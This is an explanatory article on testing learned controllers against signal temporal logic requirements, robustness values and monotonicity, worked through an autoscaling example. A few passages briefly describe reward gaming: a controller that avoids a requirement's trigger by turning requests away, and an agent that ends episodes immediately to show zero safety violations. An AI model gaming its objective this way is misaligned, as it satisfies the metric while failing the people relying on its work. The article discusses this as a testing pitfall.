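# Temporal-logic robustness and monotonicity as specifications for testing learned controllers

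## What is being checked, and why reward is not enough

A learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, that repeatedly reads the state of a physical or computer system and chooses an action. Researchers have trained such controllers to pick the picture quality of streamed video, divide radio capacity among the users of a mobile network, and keep a simulated car on its track. Many learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and training adjusts the model to increase the total reward. Papers also call the trained model a policy or an agent.

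Before a learned controller runs anything that matters, someone has to write down what it must do and check that it does it. One way is to write a formula in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen. For example, a formula can require that whenever responses become too slow, they recover within five minutes. A program can then compute by how much each recorded run meets or misses that requirement. Another way is to write a rule for how the action should change when an input changes, such as that more traffic should never lead to fewer servers. Engineers often know these rules better than they know the right action itself.

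### The loop and its record

El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, explains control with an oven. A sensor reads the temperature, a controller sets the heater, the heater changes the temperature, and the sensor reads the result. The controller and system form a closed loop, in which each action changes what the controller sees next. This makes mistakes harder to judge than in an image classifier, for example. The controller may correct a wrong setting a moment later, or the setting may push the system into a state that training never covered, where the controller has to make its next decision.

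Suppose a web service runs on a variable number of servers. Once a minute, a learned controller reads the request load, the latency (how long a request waits for its answer) and the processor use, then sets the number of servers for the next minute. This is a common job, which cloud engineers call autoscaling. Production systems mostly do it with simple rules. Kubernetes, the most widely deployed software for running services across many machines, by default compares one measure of use against a threshold, according to Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*. They also report that, after more than a decade of research, learned controllers still do not do this kind of work in production at scale.

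A trace is the recorded values of a system's signals over one run. Five minutes of one might look like this:

| Minute | Requests per second | Latency (ms) | Processor use | Servers chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 180 | 55% | 10 |
| 1 | 2,600 | 210 | 72% | 12 |
| 2 | 3,900 | 340 | 89% | 16 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 310 | 69% | 18 |
| 4 | 4,100 | 230 | 63% | 17 |

A run in which a service's latency stays above 300 milliseconds for two minutes and then recovers violates a requirement that latency always stay below that limit, but satisfies a requirement that the service recover within five minutes of any breach.

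### Why a good average is weak evidence

The usual way to evaluate a controller is to run it on test workloads and average the reward. Suppose the reward subtracts one point a minute for every running server, and 50 points for every minute in which latency exceeds 300 ms. A controller that always runs 12 servers and never exceeds the limit averages −12 a minute. Another runs 11 servers and exceeds the limit for 20 minutes every evening, yet it scores higher, at about −11.7. A heavier penalty only reduces how often a controller can exceed the limit and still score higher. At 1,000 points a minute, the 11-server controller still scores higher if it exceeds the limit for 20 minutes once a fortnight.

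Khilji and colleagues call it a category error to turn a service target into one term of a reward, because the system must meet the target, and a reward lets it trade the target against other terms. "Category error" is perhaps a little strong, since many real service targets already allow a percentage of slow requests. But a percentage over a stated period is still a limit, which a weight in a sum does not impose.

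Better reward design does not solve the separate problem of rare failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) points out that a tester who samples runs at random needs at least N runs to be confident that a controller fails in fewer than one run in N. In the paper's example, a simulated humanoid learned to stand over 300,000 training episodes, and the finished controller fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need roughly 330,000 random episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a single fall, which is more than the training took. In the server example, a controller that mishandles one day in 10,000 has a 99 per cent chance of getting through 100 test days without failing, in which case the fault would not lower its average reward over those days.

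More computing allows more test runs, but only from the conditions the tester thought to sample. In *Property-Driven Evaluation of RL-Controllers in Self-Driving Datacenters*, Chakravarthy, Narodytska and colleagues describe this problem at the software company VMware, where a system periodically retrained its controller on customers' data and someone had to decide each time whether to replace the old one. They argue that reward on a test set is a poor basis for that decision, because a neural network can behave unreliably on an input that closely resembles ones it handled well. Controllers with nearly equal reward can differ considerably in how sensibly they respond to their inputs.

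*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that assigns up to 30 units of radio capacity to one group of users on a mobile network. In a quiet state, with little traffic and few active devices, it assigned 3 units. Shifting its inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1, by no more than 0.001 made it assign 29. A mistake like that could persist for a long time without noticeably lowering the controller's average reward, since it wastes capacity when nobody is short of it.

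A learned controller's advantage in reward also depends on the baseline. Khilji and colleagues re-ran a well-known learned autoscaler with a ten-second delay in its measurements. It beat the simple threshold rule bundled with the simulator by 965 cost units. When they replaced that rule with one equivalent to the standard Kubernetes autoscaler, which has safeguards against jitter, the lead shrank to 23, with the same controller, workloads and cost measure. In their tests without the delay, the standard rule had a lower cost than the learned controller.

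Many evaluations report more than reward. *Learning to Remember* (2026), which describes another learned autoscaler, lists processor use, latency from the median to the 99th percentile, compliance with two latency targets, the average number of running copies of the service and the total change in that number over the test. These figures describe the controller much better than reward alone, but they still condense 1,000 steps from one test window. Success rates in robotics have drawn a similar criticism. *SPECOLA* (2026), which describes a tool for evaluating robots against written specifications, cites the complaint by Kress-Gazit and colleagues that a success rate gives little information about how well a robot carried out a task or how it fails.

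Low reward also does not reliably mark the places where a controller is close to failing. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compared several ways of searching for failures. Reward-driven searches did well where a region of low reward surrounded the failures, but fell furthest behind the paper's own method where reward was uninformative or misleading.

### No answer key

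A tester can check an image classifier against labels, but has no labels for a controller that learned from reward. Zangooei and colleagues write that there is "no predefined ground truth for the expected behavior at a given state". In the trace above, whether 18 servers was the right number at minute 3, or 17 would have been enough, depends on the traffic over the next few minutes, which nobody knew at the time. A tester could work out the best choice afterwards, but would then be judging the controller using information it didn't have when it made the choice.

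Even without knowing the correct decision for every situation, engineers know which outcomes are intolerable and how long they can tolerate a bad one. They usually also know which way a decision should move as conditions change. Zangooei and colleagues stress that writing down such an expectation requires knowledge of the system, but no deep knowledge of the model or its training.

A controller can meet these requirements and still perform badly. One that always runs 500 servers will keep latency low, and its decision can never change in the wrong direction because it never changes. *CORE-RL* (2026) similarly warns that an agent can reach zero safety violations by ending every episode immediately, which makes it safe but useless. Reward is therefore still needed to measure how well the controller does its job, but checking the requirements can reveal problems that a good average reward hides.

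### Testing, proving, monitoring

Testing means running the controller, in a simulator or on the real system, and evaluating the requirement on each trace. A pass covers only the runs that took place, unless the tester drew them at random. In that case, n runs without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n under conditions like those sampled. A tester can instead use falsification, which searches for a counterexample, an input that makes the closed loop violate its requirement. Finding one proves that the system can fail, but a search that finds none is much weaker evidence that it can't. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classes falsification among the methods with weaker guarantees than proof.

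Proving uses a network verifier, a program that takes the network and a range for each input. It either establishes that a property holds everywhere in those ranges, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. A pass covers infinitely many inputs, including untested ones, but usually only a single decision. Whether latency recovers over the next five minutes also depends on the servers and the customers, so a proof about the whole loop needs a model of them too. A simple oven can be modeled with one equation, but Khilji and colleagues observe that in a web service, the effect of an action spreads through queues and competing workloads that no simulator reproduces fully.

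In monitoring, a program called a monitor evaluates the requirement while the system is in operation. It needs no model of the system and works under conditions that nobody simulated. A pass means only that the requirement has held so far on this run. The verdict can also be delayed. If the requirement allows five minutes for recovery, the monitor cannot yet report success or failure two minutes into a breach.

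### One run or two decisions

"Latency recovers within five minutes of any breach" is a requirement on a single run, so a long enough trace shows whether that run met it. "Higher load never means fewer servers, other things equal" compares the controller's decisions in situations that differ only in load. At minute 2, the trace contains the decision for 3,900 requests per second, a latency of 340 ms and 89 per cent processor use, but not the decision for 4,200 requests per second with the same latency and processor use, because that situation did not arise. A trace might happen to include two minutes that differ only in load, and so expose a violation, but it could never show that there are no violations.

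A property that compares two runs or two decisions in this way is called a two-run property. A tester checks it differently, by giving the network both inputs and comparing the outputs. Many deployed controllers are deterministic and take whichever action the network scores highest. The same input therefore always produces the same action, so the tester can query any pair of inputs without running a simulation.

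### "Robust" and "monotonic"

"Robustness" and "monotonicity" each have several meanings in this literature, sometimes within one project. The left column gives each meaning its own name.

| Term | Meaning | In the server example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness value | The number that signal temporal logic gives a trace: positive if the trace meets the requirement, negative if it breaks it, with the size as the margin | Latency peaked at 340 ms, so "latency stays below 300 ms" scores −40 |
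| Input robustness | A small change in the inputs changes the action by no more than a stated amount | A 1 per cent error in measured load shifts the choice by at most one server |
| Policy monotonicity | Raising one input, with the others fixed, moves the action only in the expected direction, up to a tolerance | Higher load with equal latency and processor use never means fewer servers |
| Trend check | Values along one trace rise or fall in the expected order | Load rose every minute, so the server count should not have fallen |
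| Formula monotonic in its threshold | Loosening a limit in the formula can never turn a pass into a failure | A run that stays below 300 ms also stays below 400 ms |

A controller can have one kind of robustness and lack the other. The radio controller that jumped from 3 units to 29 has very poor input robustness in that state, but a trace through that state would probably score well on any requirement about service quality, because the users got more capacity than they needed.

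A controller can also fail the trend check while satisfying policy monotonicity, or the reverse. In the trace above, load rose from minute 3 to minute 4 while the server count fell from 18 to 17, so the trend check fails. Policy monotonicity may still hold, because latency and processor use fell over the same minute and either could justify releasing a server. Conversely, every recorded trace could pass the trend check while the network violates policy monotonicity at some input that no trace visited. Chakravarthy and colleagues call a controller monotone if its actions stay in order along a trace, whereas Zangooei and colleagues call it monotone if it passes the comparison of two decisions. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) applies the word to the controlled system, which is monotone if raising its state or its input can never lower its response.

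### Where the logics came from

Temporal logic entered computing as a way to reason about programs that are not supposed to stop, such as operating systems. Earlier work on correctness dealt with programs that compute a result and end. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, adapted a logic of tenses for this purpose. The paper concentrates on invariance (something holds throughout) and eventuality (whenever one thing happens, another follows sooner or later), and deliberately leaves aside how long the response takes. Its descendant is now known as linear temporal logic. In 1990, Ron Koymans introduced metric temporal logic, which attaches time bounds to the operators. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, created signal temporal logic (STL) by taking a bounded real-time logic of this family and adding a mapping from real-valued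 signals to true-or-false statements. In a typical use from circuit design, described in a later article by Maler and Ničković, a signal must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and each time a trigger rises, the signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. Nickovic explained in a doctoral thesis that proving things about non-trivial continuous systems remained very difficult, so it made sense to check their behaviour one trace at a time.

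## Writing a requirement in signal temporal logic

The smallest formulas in STL are comparisons such as `latency ≤ 200` or `servers ≥ 12`. Each compares a number at a single moment with a constant. The number can be the value of one signal or something computed from several, such as the distance between two cars. Longer formulas join comparisons with "not", "and" and "or", and with the temporal operators "always", "eventually" and "until". Every temporal operator has a time window, whose start and end are measured forward from the moment the operator is evaluated.

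| Formula | True at time t when |
|---|---|
| `latency ≤ 200` | the latency at t is 200 ms or less |
| `not A` | A is false at t |
| `A and B` | A and B are both true at t |
| `A or B` | at least one of them is true at t |
| `always[a,b] A` | A is true at every moment from t + a to t + b |
| `eventually[a,b] A` | A is true at one or more moments from t + a to t + b |
| `A until[a,b] B` | B is true at some moment u from t + a to t + b, and A is true from t up to, but not including, u |

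A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at time 0. "If A then B" is short for `(not A) or B`, so it is true whenever A is false, which causes a problem discussed later.

*Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2013) uses a grammar with only comparisons, "not", "and" and "until", because these are enough to define the other operators. `eventually[a,b] A` means `true until[a,b] A`, and `always[a,b] A` means `not eventually[a,b] (not A)`.

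Definitions of "until" differ on whether the left-hand side must still hold at the moment the right-hand side first becomes true. In the trace from the previous section, the server count first reaches 16 at minute 2, when latency is 340 ms. Latency was 180 and 210 ms in the two minutes before. The formula `(latency ≤ 300) until[0,3] (servers ≥ 16)` is therefore true if the left-hand side only has to hold before minute 2. It is false under the definition in *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026), which requires the left-hand side to hold at minute 2 as well. Anyone who uses "until" should check which definition their tool implements.

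### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose the web service's operators want latency to return to 200 ms or less within 3 minutes. To turn this into a formula, they have to choose signals, thresholds, time windows and a run length.

"Latency" could be the median over each minute, the average or the 99th percentile. These are different signals, and a service with a median of 150 ms can still keep one customer in a hundred waiting for two seconds. The example uses whichever figure the latency column of the trace records. The sentence supplies the threshold, 200 ms, and "within 3 minutes" becomes a window:

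`eventually[0,3] (latency ≤ 200)`

This only covers the start of the run. If latency is low at minute 0, the formula is true whatever happens afterwards. The requirement should apply from every minute, so it needs an "always" in front:

`always[0,3] eventually[0,3] (latency ≤ 200)`

The outer window sets the starting minutes for which the requirement must hold. A full-day test would use `always[0,1440]`, but four starting points are easier to check by hand.

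The last of these starting points is minute 3. Evaluating the inner part there requires latency values up to minute 6, so the run must last at least 6 minutes. In general, the required length for nested windows is the sum of their end points. For parts joined by "and" or "or", it is the longer of the lengths the parts require.

The recorded latencies from minute 0 to minute 4 were 180, 210, 340, 310 and 230 ms. At minute 0 the inner part is true because latency is below 200. At minute 1 the window covers 210, 340, 310 and 230, and none of these is 200 or less. The formula is therefore false whatever the latencies in minutes 5 and 6, so a trace can show a failure even when it is too short to show a pass.

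Many people would write the requirement with a condition, "whenever latency is above 200, it returns to 200 or less within 3 minutes":

`always[0,3] (if latency > 200 then eventually[0,3] (latency ≤ 200))`

The condition doesn't change which traces satisfy the formula. It lifts the obligation only at minutes when latency is 200 or less, and the obligation is already met at those minutes because the window starts at 0 and so includes the present.

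A condition matters when its threshold differs from the target. A service that stays at 250 ms all day satisfies "Whenever latency is above 300 ms, it returns to 200 ms or less within 3 minutes." On the recorded trace, latency first exceeds 300 ms at minute 2, so it has to reach 200 ms by minute 5. Meeting that deadline would also satisfy the requirement for minute 3, when latency is also above 300 ms. The trace ends at minute 4 with latency at 230 ms, so we can't yet tell whether the requirement is met.

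None of these formulas requires latency to stay low after it falls. A single minute at 195 ms between two long breaches would satisfy them. Requiring the recovery to last at least two minutes changes the inner part to `eventually[0,3] always[0,2] (latency ≤ 200)` and increases the run length to 8 minutes.

### Three formulas from a competition

The ARCH competition compares tools for testing and verifying systems that combine software with physical processes. In its falsification category, each tool searches for inputs that make a simulated system violate a formula. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists the formulas, three of which appear here in words instead of symbols.

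| Name | System | Formula (times in seconds) | Needs | Shortest run allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Car with an automatic gearbox | `always[0,20] (speed < 120)` | 20 s | 33 s |
| NN | Neural network that positions a levitating magnet | `always[1,37] (if error > tolerance then eventually[0,2] always[0,1] (error < tolerance))` | 40 s | 40 s |
| SC | Recurrent neural network that controls a steam condenser | `always[30,35] (87 ≤ pressure and pressure ≤ 87.5)` | 35 s | 35 s |

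AT1 requires the car's speed to stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The gearbox follows hand-written rules, so testing AT1 means checking whether any sequence of throttle and brake inputs can bring the car to 120 in that time. Jin and colleagues set the same number, in miles per hour, for a similar model. Simulated runs last longer than 20 seconds because other formulas for the same car have longer windows.

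NN is a settling requirement. The input is the magnet's target position, called the reference, which varies between 1 and 3. The error is the distance between the magnet and the reference, and the tolerance is 0.005 plus 3 per cent of the reference, so 0.035 at position 1 and 0.095 at position 3. Whenever the error exceeds the tolerance, a full second within tolerance must begin within 2 seconds.

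Unlike in the latency example, the condition changes the meaning of this formula. Suppose the magnet has been within tolerance for a while, drifts out, and returns for good exactly 2 seconds later. The formula holds. Without the condition it would fail, because half a second before the drift, the next full second within tolerance is still 2.5 seconds away.

A settling requirement more commonly has a jump in the reference as its condition, as in Nenzi's (2021) lecture slides *Signal Temporal Logic*. The ARCH formula doesn't mention changes in the reference, so it also applies when the magnet drifts away while the reference is constant. One version of the benchmark requires jumps in the reference to be at least 3 seconds apart, which is just enough time for the magnet to settle in 2 seconds and stay settled for 1.

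SC puts no limit on the pressure for the first 30 seconds, which is reasonable for a system that needs time to settle. But if a high pressure at second 10 could damage the condenser, the specification would need a second formula with a wider band for the early part of the run.

### Passing for the wrong reason

Another ARCH requirement for the car, AT6a, is `if always[0,30] (engine speed < 3000) then always[0,4] (speed < 35)`. If the engine reaches 3,000 rpm even once in the first 30 seconds, the condition is false, so the run passes however fast the car goes. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and a tester who mostly tries full throttle would get many passes of this kind.

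A trace can satisfy a conditional requirement only because the condition never occurred, and such a pass can hide real faults. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a model that never produces a request because of a modeling error. It satisfies "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement", but the pass is no evidence of how the system handles requests. They wrote an algorithm that finds traces that pass in this way. A tester without such a tool can report how often the condition occurred alongside the number of passes. For example, if a requirement covers recovery after latency exceeds 300 ms, and latency never exceeded 300 ms in 500 test runs, those runs contain no evidence about recovery.

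Vacuous satisfaction is a worse problem for learned controllers if the formula also supplies the training reward, because a controller can then earn the reward by keeping the condition from ever occurring. Sometimes its designers want that, as with a service that never breaches its latency limit. But they would not want a service to avoid unanswered requests by turning every request away. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), on reinforcement learning guided by temporal logic, measures vacuity for a whole policy rather than for a single trace.

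Some formulas are true on every possible trace. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people who knew temporal logic to formalize a set of English requirements. One required a vehicle's speed, v, to pass 100 at some point within the first 30 seconds and then to remain above 100 for another 20. A participant with a background in formal logic answered:

`eventually[0,30] (if v > 100 then always[0,20] (v > 100))`

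If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, so the whole formula is true, even for a parked car. If the speed stays above 100 for all 30 seconds, it stays above 100 for the first 20, so the formula is true again. The participant needed "and" instead of "if … then". Dokhanchi and colleagues' debugging program detects formulas that are always true or always false, as well as parts of a formula that don't affect the result. An easier check, which would have caught this mistake, is to evaluate each new formula on a few short traces where the correct result is obvious, including one that should fail.

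Runs that are too short can cause a different kind of false pass, depending on how the tool treats the missing time. For example, the recorded trace ends at minute 4 with latency at 230 ms, before the window in `always[5,10] (latency ≤ 200)` begins. Dokhanchi and colleagues count only the part of a window that the trace covers. The trace covers none of this window, so it passes. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in a longer version of *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models*, instead extend a trace by holding its last value. Latency then stays at 230 ms and the trace fails. Under the first convention, a 20-second run of the steam condenser would pass SC at any pressure. The ARCH rules avoid this by fixing a minimum run length for each model.

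### Letting a language model write it

Specialists make these mistakes too. Studies from 2026 that had language models write the formula from the English give very different error rates, mostly because they set different tasks and count errors differently.

Ye and Yin gave seven models 500 requirements written by experts to translate into formulas. The strong models got about 89 per cent right at the first attempt, and a newer generation of models did no better. One requirement was that a projector's blackout blind remain closed for the next 5 minutes. A small model wrote `eventually[0,300]` instead of `always[0,300]`, so a blind that closed for an instant would pass. To catch such mistakes, each formula was translated back into English. The user read that the blind "is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds", saw the mistake and corrected it in plain words. With this check, the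 strong models reached between 98.0 and 99.2 per cent. The small model improved from 17.6 to only 48.0 per cent, because it often failed to act on the corrections.

In *SCP-NL2TL*, by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), GPT-5.2 got 48 per cent of its translations wrong even after seeing twenty examples. Some of those errors come from the benchmark, which pairs 114 English sentences with conflicting reference formulas. A much older and smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task was wrong only about 2 per cent of the time, which suggests that many of GPT-5.2's errors were departures from the benchmark's conventions. Wang and colleagues also asked for each translation five times. Even where the answers agreed, 37.5 per cent were wrong, so for someone writing a requirement, asking again is a poor substitute for reading the formula.

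Requirements with units and arithmetic are harder to translate. "Within half an hour", "10,000 ft" and "200 knots" must be converted to 1,800 seconds, 3,048 meters and 102.89 meters per second before they can go into a formula. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had people check 100 translations of such requirements in each of two languages. The best systems got 53 per cent right in English and 51 per cent in Chinese, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 53 and 49 per cent. Typical errors were invented operators, faulty conversions and use of the wrong signal.

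English is also often ambiguous about when a time limit starts. "After a breach, add servers within 2 minutes and recover within 5" may mean 5 minutes from the breach or from the moment the servers were added. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) tested ChatGPT by asking it to list every valid reading of five ambiguous sentences. ChatGPT's main error was attaching a time window to the wrong moment, but five sentences and a single prompt are weak evidence.

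Better models will presumably get the arithmetic right, but they can't recover the numbers that engineers often leave out of requirements. Jin and colleagues list "better fuel-efficiency" and "signal should eventually settle" among the requirements they encountered in the car industry.

### Where a threshold comes from

The 200 ms in the running example could come from a contract, from measurements of when customers give up, or from a round number someone put in a configuration file years ago. Bad controllers pass if the threshold is too loose, and if it is too tight, every controller fails and people soon stop reading the results.

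Jin and colleagues proposed requirement mining, which fits the thresholds to what the system actually does. The engineer writes a template, a formula with blanks in place of some of its numbers. A program then repeats three steps:

1. It finds the tightest values for the blanks that all the recorded traces satisfy.
2. It uses falsification to search for a run that breaks the resulting formula.
3. If the search finds one, the program adds that run to the traces and goes back to the first step. If not, it stops and returns the formula.

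The five-row trace is just long enough to evaluate the template `always[0,1] eventually[0,3] (latency ≤ p)`. The lowest latency is 180 in the window from minute 0 and 210 in the window from minute 1, so the smallest p that satisfies the template on this trace is 210. If the search then finds a run where latency stays at 260 or more for a whole window, p has to rise to at least 260. This repeats until the search finds no run that violates the template at the current p.

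"Tightest" matters because a loose requirement is easy to satisfy and useless. Jin and colleagues give the example of requiring that a car never go faster than 500 miles per hour.

The first step is fast only if the formula is monotone in its blank, meaning that raising the value can only turn fails into passes or only turn passes into fails. The latency template has this property, so the program can use binary search. It tries the middle of the range, discards the half that cannot contain the boundary between pass and fail, and repeats. Finding a limit between 0 and 1,000 ms to the nearest millisecond takes about 10 evaluations instead of 1,000. With two blanks, trying every combination would take a million evaluations.

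Binary search can fail when a template is not monotone. Consider `(gear = 1) until[s,s+5] (gear = 2)` for a car that changes into second gear 8 seconds into the run. The formula is true only for s between 3 and 8, when the window contains the gear change. A search that starts by testing s = 0 and s = 20 gets false both times and wrongly reports that no value works. Jin and colleagues proved that no program can decide for every template whether it is monotone. Simple rules about the formula's structure can still decide many cases, and an automatic theorem prover decided each of their sample formulas, including this one, in under 0.2 seconds.

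They tried the method on the simulated gearbox. The engineers first required a speed of at most 120 miles per hour and an engine speed of at most 4,500 rpm, and the model violated this requirement. Mining returned limits of 155 miles per hour and 4,858 rpm. Another template, for how the car reaches 100 miles per hour, had one blank for a time and one for an engine speed. When the program tightened the time first, it found that the car cannot reach that speed in 12.2 seconds but can in 12.3. When it tightened the engine speed first, it found that the car can do so without exceeding 3,278 rpm, but needs about 50 seconds. When a template has several blanks, the engineer therefore has to decide which one matters most.

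A mined requirement describes what the system does, including its faults. If the autoscaler sometimes lets latency stay at 400 ms for ten minutes, mining will return a requirement that permits it. Someone still has to decide whether that number is acceptable. This review can reveal bugs. Jin and colleagues found one in an experimental diesel-engine controller this way, and one of the controller's designers confirmed it. Mining also suits a learned controller that is retrained regularly, because the requirement mined from the old version can serve as a test for the new one. However, if the search in the second step misses the worst runs, the mined threshold will be too tight, and the retrained controller may fail the test for behavior that the old one also had.

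### What a formula about one run leaves out

Many service targets limit the total time in a bad state, such as "latency may exceed 300 ms for at most 10 minutes in any hour", where the 10 minutes need not be consecutive. STL has no operator that adds up time. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds one that is true if a condition holds for at least a stated total time within a window. The paper's main example is a standard for connecting equipment such as solar inverters to the power grid. In any one-minute window, the voltage may exceed 1.7 times its normal peak for no more than 1.6 ms in total. With samples every 0.1 ms, the voltage must be at or below that level for at least 599,984 of the 600,000 time steps.

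On sampled traces, plain STL can in principle express such requirements, since a formula could list every permitted combination of good and bad samples. For 50 good minutes out of 60, however, the list would have about 75 billion entries. Chen and colleagues' claim that plain STL cannot express such requirements at all is therefore too strong for sampled traces, but they are right that in practice the logic needs a new operator.

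Oscillation is awkward for a different reason. An autoscaler that keeps adding and removing servers wastes money and can unsettle the service. The following formula forbids one version of that:

`always[0,60] not (servers ≥ 16 and eventually[1,5] (servers ≤ 12 and eventually[1,5] (servers ≥ 16)))`

The formula catches a swing from 16 to 12 and back if each half takes at most 5 minutes. It misses a controller that swings between 13 and 17, or one that takes 6 minutes each way. Jin and colleagues also point out that the engineer has to know an oscillation's size, frequency and starting time to write it down. To avoid this, they mine the opposite requirement, that the signal settles to some value within some time, and check how bad the fitted numbers are. Referring directly to the signal's frequency would be simpler, but STL can't do that because it compares values at moments in time.

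STL also cannot quantify over its own thresholds. In control theory, a system is usually called stable if, for every distance from the target, however small, there is a starting region from which the system never strays further than that distance. An STL formula has to fix both the distance and the size of the region in advance.

A signal temporal logic formula is evaluated on a single run, so it cannot express a probability across runs. For example, "Latency recovers within 3 minutes on 99 days out of 100" cannot be true or false of one day's trace. A tester can evaluate the recovery formula on each of many days and count the passes, but the 99 per cent requirement applies to that count. A formula also cannot express properties that compare two runs, because they involve decisions that a single trace does not contain.

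## Scoring a run with a robustness value

Under `latency ≤ 200`, a run that peaks at 199 ms and a run that peaks at 120 ms both pass. A robustness value also measures the margin by which each run passes. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) defined it for metric temporal logic. The paper's opening example requires a signal that drops below −10 to rise above 10 within two time units. Two signals satisfy this requirement, but one does so by such a small margin that a little noise makes it fail. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler) restated the definition for STL.

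### From margins to one number

Each comparison first gets a margin, which is the distance between the signal and the threshold, positive on the permitted side and negative on the other. Each operator then combines the values of its parts.

| Formula | Value at time t |
|---|---|
| `latency ≤ 200` | 200 minus the latency at t |
| `servers ≥ 12` | the server count at t minus 12 |
| `not A` | the value of A with its sign reversed |
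| `A and B` | the smaller of the two values |
| `A or B` | the larger of the two values |
| `always[a,b] A` | the smallest value of A from t + a to t + b |
| `eventually[a,b] A` | the largest value of A from t + a to t + b |
| `A until[a,b] B` | the largest, over all u from t + a to t + b, of the smaller of B's value at u and A's lowest value from t up to, but not including, u |

"And" takes the minimum of its parts' values because both parts have to hold, and "or" takes the maximum because one is enough. "Always" takes the minimum over the moments in its window, and "eventually" takes the maximum. The score of a trace is the formula's value at time 0. Donzé and Maler point out that the same rules give the ordinary verdict if each comparison returns +1 for true and −1 for false.

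Take the recovery requirement from the previous section, `always[0,3] eventually[0,3] (latency ≤ 200)`, and a new run of the web service:

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency (ms) | 180 | 190 | 230 | 260 | 240 | 195 | 185 |
| Margin (200 − latency) | 20 | 10 | −30 | −60 | −40 | 5 | 15 |

For each starting minute, "eventually" takes the largest margin in the window, and "always" then takes the smallest of those results. A stricter version with a 2-minute deadline, `always[0,4] eventually[0,2] (latency ≤ 200)`, uses the same seven readings.

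| Starting minute | Margins, 3-minute deadline | Largest | Margins, 2-minute deadline | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 10, −30, −60 | 20 | 20, 10, −30 | 20 |
| 1 | 10, −30, −60, −40 | 10 | 10, −30, −60 | 10 |
| 2 | −30, −60, −40, 5 | **5** | −30, −60, −40 | **−30** |
| 3 | −60, −40, 5, 15 | 15 | −60, −40, 5 | 5 |
| 4 | | | −40, 5, 15 | 15 |

The run scores +5 ms with the 3-minute deadline and −30 ms with the 2-minute deadline. Both scores come from the window that starts at minute 2.

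Scoring "until" takes more steps. In the five-minute trace used earlier, latency was 180, 210, 340 and 310 ms in minutes 0 to 3, and the server count was 10, 12, 16 and 18. For `(latency ≤ 300) until[0,3] (servers ≥ 16)`, the four possible values of u give −6, −4, 0 and −40, and the score is the largest, 0. If the tool also requires the latency condition to hold at u itself, the results are −6, −4, −40 and −40, and the score is −4. The rules compare these results even though −4 is in servers and −40 is in milliseconds.

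### What the value guarantees

Fainekos and Pappas proved that the sign of a nonzero robustness value always matches the verdict, and that the verdict stays the same if every reading changes by less than the size of that value. Any run whose latencies differ from those in the table by less than 5 ms at every minute therefore also meets the 3-minute deadline, and any run that differs by less than 30 ms at every minute misses the 2-minute one. This is useful when the readings are slightly wrong. If the latencies in the table came from a simulator accurate to within 4 ms, the real run would also meet the 3-minute deadline.

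The guarantee covers only the recorded numbers. If the learned controller had read latencies 4 ms higher during the run, it might have chosen a different number of servers, and latency could then have changed by far more than 4 ms. Fainekos and Pappas therefore combine the robustness value with a separate bound on the system. If all runs from nearby starting points stay within some distance of the recorded run, and the robustness value is larger than that distance, all of those runs pass. For a neural network in a closed loop, finding that bound is usually the hard part.

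A robustness value of exactly 0 doesn't show whether the formula is true or false. At a latency of 200 ms, `latency ≤ 200` is true and `latency < 200` is false, and both score 0. Scores of 0 are common with whole-number signals. The "until" formula above is true but scores 0 because the server count reached exactly 16. Changing the threshold to 15.5 gives the same verdict for every whole number of servers and raises the score to 0.5.

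The value can also be smaller than the real margin. Suppose a service always runs 10 servers, and the count must always be either strictly between 9 and 12 or strictly between 8 and 11. Either range alone gives a margin of 1, so the score is 1. Together the ranges allow anything strictly between 8 and 12, so the real margin is 2. This example is adapted from Fainekos and Pappas, who show that the value never overstates the real margin. They also show that the value is exact for a passing trace if the formula combines its comparisons using only "and" and "always", and for a failing trace if it uses only "or" and "eventually".

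When a comparison combines several signals, the two definitions measure different things. Suppose two cars must stay at least 10 meters apart, and the gap is 16 meters. Donzé and Maler's value is 6, because the gap can shrink by 6 meters before the cars are too close. But if each position is off by 4 meters toward the other car, the gap is only 8 meters. Fainekos and Pappas measure distance in the space of the original signals, here the two positions, and the Euclidean distance is about 4.2 meters.

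### Between the samples

The latency calculation used seven readings and nothing between them. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, instead join the readings with straight lines and evaluate the formula at every moment. On the same trace, latency then rises above 200 ms at minute 1.25 and returns at about minute 4.9, more than 3.6 minutes later, which misses the 3-minute deadline. The score falls from +5 ms to about −13.5 ms. The worst starting point is near minute 1.6, when latency is 213.5 ms, and it is back at 213.5 ms three minutes later.

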